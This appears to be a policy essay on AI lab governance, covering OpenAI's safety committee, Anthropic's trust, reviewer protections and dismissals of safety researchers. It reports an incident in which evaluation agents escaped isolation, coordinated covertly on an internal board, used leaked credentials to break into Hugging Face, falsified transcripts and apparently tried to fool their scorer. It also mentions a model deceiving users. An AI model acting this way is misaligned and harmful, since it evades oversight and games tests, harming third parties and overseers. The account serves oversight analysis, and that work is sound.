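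Under clause 10, the SSC's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He can attend all the company board's meetings as an observer and receives all the information its directors receive. The chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He has no duty to the company's shareholders, which makes him the most independent person in OpenAI's approval chain. But if managers don't tell the company's board about a problem, the clause gives him no separate way to find out. The clause also covers only the chair. When OpenAI removed Altman from the committee in September 2024, the other members were D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, and all three now serve on both boards.

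Clause 11 is the strongest, because it lets the SSC require safeguards "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the model is below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own framework. The committee only has to be concerned about a model, not show that it crossed a threshold, so an ambiguous test need not stop it from acting. It could, for instance, have stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model deceived users. The clause mentions releases but not training runs or internal use, so the committee's authority over those depends on the broader term "model development" in clause 9. This gap is notable because OpenAI's worst known incident involved unreleased models.

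Clause 14 required that, within a year, at least one other current nonprofit director serve only on the nonprofit's board, as the SSC's chair did.

Some other clauses affect whether the committee can use these powers. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them (clause 2). The company must provide, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, and the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable (clause 13). This resource rule strongly favors a safety committee, but the two boards have mostly the same members.

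The California attorney general can take a dispute over the memorandum to court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The attorney general has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the company the foundation is supposed to oversee.

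### The SSC's record

The best evidence of how the committee works comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, because the company's directors testified under oath at the trial. According to Arroyo (2026), in *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*, Musk argued that OpenAI had betrayed its public mission by becoming a for-profit business, and he lost. The ruling left the new structure in place.

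Not For Private Gain quotes the trial transcript of Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026. Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times it had asked for more data before its final review, which delayed the model, and that nobody had pushed back.

This shows that the committee is more than a formality. Its frequent requests for more data show that it reads what it gets, and OpenAI waited for the answers. But Kolter, as quoted, doesn't identify the models or give the reasons for the delays or their length. A lack of resistance could mean that the managers accept the committee's authority, or that it has only asked for delays that matter little to them. OpenAI also had an interest in showing the court that its nonprofit was in control.

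The committee's resources are harder to defend. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help the SSC oversee the company, though it had hired people to give away money. The nonprofit also still had no chief executive. When a lawyer asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That was a reasonable answer about research, but it omits the nonprofit's most important job, which is to halt releases when necessary.

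Overlapping membership is another weakness. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to the boards of both the nonprofit and the company (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are OpenAI customers. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the nonprofit's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including Taylor, whose company Sierra builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. On safety matters, clause 8 reduces the legal conflict created by the overlap because it gives the company's directors the same duty to the mission that they have at the nonprofit. The practical problem is that the nonprofit's board is supposed to check decisions that most of its members helped to make.

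OpenAI met the one-year deadline about six weeks early by appointing Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the deal's first year, accepts that this met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. One could quibble that California's text asks for a "current" director and Christiano was new, but Delaware's version only requires two directors who are not on the company's board, and the nonprofit's board now has two such directors out of eleven. Kolter and Christiano need four votes from directors who also sit on the company's board to form a majority on the nonprofit's.

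Christiano's appointment matters much more than this count suggests. While working at OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots, and he later founded an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, though he stressed that these figures were subjective. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable. He also asked the public to judge AI companies by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, rather than treat his joining as an endorsement.

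A director like Christiano brings knowledge that a part-time committee would otherwise have to get from the managers it oversees. He can also credibly threaten to resign and say that OpenAI ignored the committee, because the company would find it hard to dismiss him as uninformed. But like any other part-time director, he has only a few hours for the work.

The company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission (clause 17). The first was due around the end of October 2026, and OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain checked in September. A useful report would include how often the SSC had required a delay or a safeguard, and how many staff it had.

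A stock-market listing could change some of this. OpenAI filed preliminary papers for one in June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Under the memorandum, the nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to give up its right to appoint the company's directors. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the SSC's powers, but with no fixed period.

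### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders put the independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), outside the board. The trust is designed to have five trustees, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Paul Christiano was one of the first five. The trust chooses directors and, according to Anthropic's announcement of a new trustee, advises them and the company's leaders, but it doesn't review models. Trustees choose their own successors, so neither the chief executive nor the investors can appoint allies to it.

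The trust's power comes from a special class of shares, Class T, which nobody else can hold under the original design. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the number of directors it elects grew in stages, as time passed and the company raised money. By the time Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, the trust's share elected four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before the listing, sets out five share classes:

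| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | Public and other investors | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

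The trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can only change who sits on the board, and the board would then have to dismiss him. The trustees get no profit from the share and can't sell it, so they don't lose money if a release is delayed.

The trust's four-to-three majority may also be weaker than it appears. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have the majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Head Topics expects the founders to control. If the trustees wanted a board that would halt a training run Amodei supports, they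 could fill three seats with people who agree with them. But if the seventh director and the three elected by shareholders sided with Amodei, the trust's directors would lose the vote four to three, and the trustees couldn't replace the seventh director without the committee's consent.

Stock-exchange rules would normally require independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president and co-founder Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee. The trust's formal control therefore allowed a founder to help limit that control.

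Anthropic's 2023 design also allowed large supermajorities of shareholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company reasoned, sensibly, that the trust was an experiment and might go wrong. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' Class E shares presumably serve this purpose. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to oppose their board. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees could vote with the founders in a similar dispute.

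Anthropic's arrangement works only as long as its founders and staff want it to, so it is a weak protection against them. Their influence isn't necessarily bad for safety. Many people joined Anthropic because they worried about AI, and they might defend a cautious founder against careless trustees. But they also own shares in a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and one could say the same of this committee. Narasimhan knows an industry in which companies must prove a product is safe before selling it, and AI developers could learn from that practice. But neither man has worked as an AI safety researcher,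 so they depend on Anthropic's staff for technical judgements even more than OpenAI's committee depends on OpenAI's staff.

The listing gave public investors a stake but little control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each of the seven remaining founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of them can decide most shareholder votes. Investors did gain a right to sue, because Delaware law lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation go to court if its directors fail to balance profit with the public benefit. Shareholders of a listed company need only $2 million worth of shares to do this, while those of a private company need 2% of the shares, which would have cost about $22 billion at Anthropic's offer price. Such a suit could accuse the board of too much caution or too little, and courts would probably defer to any informed decision by directors without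 a personal interest in it.

A listing also makes the financial effect of delaying a model public. At Anthropic's first-day market value of around $2 trillion, a 5% fall after a postponed model would erase $100 billion, and every employee with shares would see it. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Amodei said on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident in its systems, and "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Such warnings make it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company misled them, but they don't bind the board to delay anything.

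Anthropic's commitments to suppliers may limit its board more than its shareholders do. The Tech Portal puts these commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within 12 months. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in 2023 but still helped reverse the board's decision to fire Sam Altman. A long pause at Anthropic would leave the company with less revenue to pay its suppliers, whoever elects its directors.

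### Founders and parent companies

Meta and xAI have no separate body between the founder and the board. Mark Zuckerberg is both chairman and chief executive of Meta, and he holds roughly 60% of its votes with well under a fifth of its shares, because his shares carry ten votes each. Meta's directors could outvote him on a release, but he could start replacing them the same day. Elon Musk has a similar position at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Lichtenberg (2026) compares Anthropic's share classes with these arrangements in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Class F share resembles them, but Anthropic's founders have to agree among themselves and can't elect most of the board.

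xAI also shows that a company can easily drop a legal purpose. Musk founded it in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law, a form similar to Anthropic's and OpenAI's. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had given up this status by May 2024. Nobody outside had the right to object, and hardly anyone noticed for more than a year. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, and the nonprofit must notify the attorney general first.

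The one safety advantage of founder control is that a founder can ignore the stock market. A hired chief executive who postpones a big product might be fired after two bad quarters, but Zuckerberg can't be. He delayed Meta's Muse model over safety and security concerns in 2026 without needing anyone's approval. But founder control also makes the safety of the models depend on one person's judgement, and reviewers who disagree with him can't appeal to anyone.

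Google DeepMind is further from board oversight than the other labs. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to Alphabet's management, which answers to a board that is also responsible for search, advertising, YouTube and other businesses. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the shareholder votes. Talks over separate legal status for DeepMind failed, and it has no outside trustees and no independent directors with authority over its models. Alphabet's size might make it easier to delay a release, because the company's survival doesn't depend on the next model. But its directors have no special duty to the public and may spend little time on any one division. Microsoft's board is in a similar position, except that no founder can override it.

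*Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute by the law professor Maroussia Lévesque (2026), compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that legal form makes little difference in the end. Lévesque argues that all three need vast amounts of capital and resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. She is probably right about the general direction. OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures both weakened as the companies raised more money, and each now leaves founders, staff or investors with great influence. But it is too strong to say this of all three, because the two delays requested by the SSC held OpenAI up for at least some time, and an ordinary company would have had no committee to request them.

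### Should the law require a safety committee?

A common proposal is for every frontier lab to have a board committee for safety. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices, including a board risk committee. On average, respondents agreed with all 50. Stronger versions of the proposal would make the committee mandatory and give it independent members, a budget and the right to stop a release.

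Other industries offer precedents. Before the two 737 MAX crashes, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety, and in 2021 a Delaware court allowed shareholders to sue the directors partly for that reason. In 2019, as part of a $5 billion settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required Facebook (now Meta) to set up an independent privacy committee on its board. An independent nominating committee chooses its members, and removing one takes a supermajority. The regulator said this would end Mark Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over privacy decisions. Similar rules on appointment and removal could protect a safety committee at a company controlled by its founder.

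The main objection to such committees is that they often fail. Boeing created a safety committee in August 2019, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of one of its airliners in flight. US law requires large banks to have a risk committee. Silicon Valley Bank had one, but the bank went without a chief risk officer for about eight months before it collapsed in March 2023. A committee that exists only on paper can even do harm if executives cite its approval as proof that a model is safe and feel less responsible themselves. Weber likewise complained that collegial bodies divide responsibility.

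Suitable people are also scarce. A useful member must understand frontier models, have no financial interest in them, and be willing to spend several hundred hours a year reading test reports. Many people who understand the models own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one. Critics of mandates add that fear of liability could make directors reject useful models, and that a rule written for OpenAI may not suit a division of Alphabet.

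These objections apply more to a bare requirement to have a committee than to a well-equipped committee. The members could have a few full-time analysts who work only for them and have direct access to the models. A lab that spends tens of billions on computers can easily afford this. The law could also bar a release until the committee consents, and require the company to publish how often the committee withheld consent. OpenAI's memorandum already contains much of this design, including the right to resources. The SSC could ask for analysts now, and under clause 13 the nonprofit's own board would make the final decision on whether to provide them.

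## What evidence reaches the reviewers

Even a board committee with its own analysts, or a reviewer with a veto and a secure job, would work mostly from material that other people had selected. The team that trained the model may choose the tests, decide how many days to spend on them, run the software that monitors for misbehaviour, and write the summary the reviewer reads. The reviewer can refuse to approve the model, but needs a reason, and has to find it in that summary or think of it alone.

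Some of this dependence is unavoidable. The people who trained a model often know best how to test it, and nobody has time to read all the raw records. A summary can also mislead unintentionally. A researcher who has watched a model cheat on tests for months, and has fixed most of the cheats, may leave the latest one out of the summary because it seems routine. The reviewer can ask for more data, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has often done, but only if she notices that something is missing.

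OpenAI has described one such gap. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too flattering and agreeable, and it withdrew the update within days. In May it wrote that its pre-release checks had included no specific test for this behaviour. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the test scores and a trial with users looked good. The testers were right, but they had no measurements to support their impression.

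### Shortened testing at OpenAI

The original release of GPT-4o, on 13 May 2024, had already caused a dispute over testing time. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date in advance and that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. One unnamed source said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that the time had been sufficient but tight, and that the company was rethinking its approach. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for staff.

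In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that testers had nine days to assess GPT-4o before its launch, and that a fuller analysis afterward found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's published assessment, released in August, rated persuasion risk as medium, a level at which its framework permitted release. More time might therefore not have changed the decision to launch, but if the Journal is right, OpenAI made that decision on incomplete evidence.

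The Financial Times reported on 11 April 2025, citing eight people familiar with the testing, that staff and outside groups had only days to assess OpenAI's new models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI released on 16 April. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. A former employee also objected that OpenAI often tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released.

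OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that the versions it tested were basically identical to the ones it released. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

Automation works well for dangers that somebody has already turned into a test, because a computer can run thousands of cases overnight. It works less well for the dangers that GPT-4's testers took two months to find, because people first had to work out what to look for. The newspaper's sources were anonymous and may have had grievances, but METR, which examined o3 before its release, also wrote that it had done so in a relatively short time.

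OpenAI published its revised framework four days after the article, and the framework sets no minimum testing period. The company doesn't routinely disclose how long its testers had, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the periods have since become longer or shorter. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Mark Chen described faster releases, but OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A few days of tests had been enough to cause alarm about the original Astra, so a short test can produce an unwelcome result if the danger is easy to see.

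### The Hugging Face incident, decision by decision

Before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI's staff had seen important warning signs for weeks, but the people who could have acted on them either didn't learn of them or didn't recognise them. The fullest account is OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), so most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from OpenAI.

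OpenAI was measuring hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to break into a program through one particular flaw. It ran many copies of its models as agents, which act on a computer without step-by-step instructions, and each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. The set includes 198 tasks that no model has solved, and some of those are probably impossible. Agents that got stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

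The agents had begun to communicate two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file posted a request for it on an internal service that supplied software to the agents. Others found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May agents had also used it to reach the internet. Around then an internal team saw both the activity on the board and forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not named the team or disclosed whether the team told anyone. The researchers running the training could presumably have paused it, and whoever ran the service could have taken it offline.

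On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and realised that agents were using the service as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The word "advised" suggests somebody else could still have stopped it, perhaps the researchers who ran the evaluation or the responders' managers. OpenAI has not disclosed who received the advice.

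The advice is more understandable than it may now seem. A test of hacking ability is bound to produce activity that resembles hacking, so the responders had an innocent explanation. Their usual job was to protect the company's systems from intruders, whereas someone responsible for the models' behaviour might have asked why agents that should have been isolated were working together. OpenAI later acknowledged that such behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), the company concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (making a model do what its developers intend) as of security.

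Late on 4 July the agents overloaded the service and crashed it. The next day responders found that somebody had gained administrator rights over it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known routes. Incident response leaders still did not know about the message board or grasp its importance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cleared the board by 6 July and believed it had fixed the problem. Both accounts can be true if engineers wiped the board during the repair without telling their superiors what it was.

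OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, passing up the last good opportunity to keep them off. The company has not disclosed who decided to restart them. It now plans to define who approves "restoration" after such an incident, so who had that authority may have been unclear at the time. The repair closed some holes in the software but did not change the models, one of which had trained while the board existed. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

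The agents then set up a new board and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. From 11 to 13 July they used these credentials to break into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's staff could have ended the evaluation at any moment, but nobody there seems to have noticed what the agents were doing. OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had applied this mainly to internal coding work and less to research runs. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

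The agents did not alert humans either. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) searched about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, and none in which one did.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, this time about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. Five and a half hours later, responders began to stop the evaluation. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and on 20 July asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled some of them in response to the attack, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably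 responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

No public source shows that either the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the SSC heard about any of these events before 20 July. OpenAI mentions both bodies in its technical report only in connection with the later investigation and repairs. The earliest dated sign of the SSC's involvement is a company statement of 24 July, in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), describing a review overseen by the committee. Somebody may have told the committee earlier, but if the heads of incident response did not know about the message board in early July, the directors probably didn't either. If the committee had known in June, it could at least have asked for the evaluation to stop, weeks before the eventual pauses.

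Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight matters here because nobody outside the company knows how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. OpenAI now plans to list the kinds of behaviour that staff must report upwards, including unauthorised coordination between agents. Such a rule would have required the team that saw the board in May to report it.

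### When a second review adds little

Labs often cite the number of reviews a model passes through. How much the later reviews add depends on whether the reviewers examine the evidence themselves.

Suppose a first review misses 20% of dangers, and a second review that started from scratch would also miss 20%. If their errors are unrelated, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of dangers get through both. Now suppose the second reviewers accept the first team's summary in 70% of cases. A danger that the first team missed isn't in its summary, so the second review can't catch it in those cases. In the other 30%, the second reviewers look for themselves and still miss 20% of dangers. The share of dangers that gets through both reviews is therefore 0.2 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.2 × 0.76 = 15.2%.

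The same calculation gives the effect of several possible improvements:

| Arrangement | Dangers that get through |
|---|---|
| One review | 20.0% |
| Two reviews, the second accepts the summary in 70% of cases | 15.2% |
| The same, plus a third review that accepts the second's summary in 70% of cases | 11.6% |
| Two reviews, the second accepts the summary in only 40% of cases | 10.4% |
| Two reviews, 70% acceptance, but the first misses only 10% of dangers | 7.6% |
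| Two reviews with unrelated errors | 4.0% |

All the percentages are assumptions, but a lab can use the comparison to decide how to improve its reviews. On these figures, giving the first testers enough time to halve their misses helps much more than adding a third committee. Persuading the second reviewers to open the raw records more often helps slightly more than adding the committee.

The model does not account for how good senior reviewers are at noticing a bad argument in a summary, even if its facts are complete, or at asking questions the testers did not think of. But on 5 July OpenAI's leaders had no summary that mentioned the message board, and they would not have learned of it by talking longer among themselves.

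### What METR could check

After the attack, OpenAI invited METR to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in late July and August. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, mainly about the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

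OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the attack. They could check these against a separate copy of the message board. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 about attacking Hugging Face, they could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the first set. These came from a simpler search that the investigators could understand and test. This time they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for nearly all the others.

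An internal reviewer could use the same method. If the training team gives her a table of test results, she can compare it with a record the team didn't select, such as the log of computing jobs, and ask about any runs missing from the table.

With the fuller set and more time, the investigators found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In these places, the transcript showed the agent running one command while the computer ran another. All the examples they found were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed had affected the logs given to its graders or monitors. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received.

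The two reports also differ on the agents' goal. OpenAI describes them as trying to find the solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Better protection for the answers might prevent a repeat if OpenAI is right, but if Wijk and colleagues are right, the company also has to worry about how far it can trust its test scores.

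The investigators depended on summaries too. Most transcripts were far too long to read, so the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, do much of the analysis. The model made errors that they overlooked for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was examining. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but could not rule this out.

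Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on the forum LessWrong welcomed the work but criticised OpenAI's terms. One argued that a report should not be called independent if the company can redact it and the people writing it need the company's goodwill for future access. The investigators acknowledged part of this problem. They wrote that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again had influenced some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI did invite them back twice when their data proved incomplete, and they reported that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

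The narrow questions limit the evidence more than the redactions do. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators therefore did not assess why staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June or who restarted it on 7 July, although both dates fell within the period they covered. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, as Greenblatt (2026) noted in a summary under the same title. The public has only OpenAI's account of the decisions to continue and restart the evaluation, though the California attorney general's lawsuit over the attack may reveal more.

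## Protection for reviewers who disagree

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, about five weeks after they published their report. It dismissed two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on the same day. The three and the company disagree about the reasons. Whatever the reasons, colleagues may think of these dismissals the next time they have an unwelcome finding to report.

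### What a reviewer can lose

AI labs pay staff partly in shares, which employees usually earn in instalments over several years. An employee who leaves loses her unvested shares, the ones she hasn't yet earned. Suppose a reviewer has $3 million in unvested shares and thinks a formal objection to a launch has a 2% chance of getting her fired. Her expected loss is $60,000. If a colleague's unexplained dismissal raises her estimate to 10%, her expected loss rises to $300,000, even though nobody has threatened her. She bears that loss alone, while most of the people who benefit from a safer model are strangers. She may wait for stronger evidence or for her next batch of shares, and by then the company may have released the model.

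OpenAI has reduced this risk for new staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that the company had stopped requiring them to work for a minimum period before earning any shares, partly so that they could take risks without fearing early dismissal.

Confidentiality terms make disagreeing even riskier for reviewers. A dismissed reviewer can't show anyone the test results she thinks justify her position, so a prospective employer knows only that her previous employer stopped trusting her.

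### OpenAI's exit terms

Until May 2024, OpenAI could use shares that employees had already earned to deter them from criticising the company after they left. Vox reported that month that departing employees could lose these vested shares if they refused to promise never to criticise OpenAI and to keep that promise secret. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and Transformer reported that he said he had given up his equity to be able to criticise the company. The New York Times put the equity's value at about $1.7 million.

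Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents containing such terms, some signed by executives, including Altman. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and released them from the promise, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

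The terms of OpenAI's secret agreements didn't stop reviewers from objecting while they worked there, but they kept some former reviewers out of the public debate. Because the agreements were secret, outsiders couldn't tell how many critics were staying silent.

Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies. Meta still enforces such a clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. Meta obtained an arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. She was not a safety reviewer, but the threat of similar fines could discourage Meta's reviewers from criticizing the company publicly.

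### Who decides what researchers publish

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with colleagues on the dangers of large language models. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions, including that Google tell her who had objected, and said she would otherwise agree on a date to leave. In December Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and its authors had allowed only a day for an internal review that needed two weeks. Colleagues replied that Google rarely enforced the two-week rule.

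In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, and said she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

Even when an employee has broken a sensible rule, a company can enforce it only because she is a nuisance. Outsiders can't detect this unless they know how the company treats other people who break the same rule, and they rarely know that.

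The Financial Times reported in April 2025, based on interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and required more people to approve publications. Staff also said the company was reluctant to publish results that made Google's Gemini model look worse than its rivals. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security flaws.

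Two disputes over publication at OpenAI involved a director and an economist. In October 2023 Altman complained to the director, Helen Toner, about a paper she had co-written that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. According to The New York Times, he thought the paper could harm the company while a regulator was investigating it. The economist, Tom Cunningham, left OpenAI in September 2025. Wired reported that he had told colleagues his team was torn between rigorous research and advocacy for the company. After he left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects.

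Companies pay for this research, and some of it is too dangerous to publish. But if a lab mostly publishes reassuring results, outsiders get a more favourable picture of its models than its own reviewers have. A researcher who expects the company to block a paper may also never start the experiment.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed had worked together on a 2025 position paper about chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Their OpenAI jobs supplied evidence and methods for safety review:

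- Korbak studied how well people can monitor models' reasoning and co-wrote the company's safety strategy.
- Wang co-led the programme for safety cases. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier development, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that called for it.
- Balesni tested models for misaligned behaviour and was seeking an agreement among companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor.

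On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a design that made it more capable but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". OpenAI then began a leak investigation.

A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes what followed. OpenAI suspected the three of passing design secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Security staff called them and others to meetings and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. On some of the phones, they found chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal that were set to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI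 Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

The researchers have used posts, interviews and an open letter (Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) to describe the reasons they heard.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job |
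| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people supported his work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents |
| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes |

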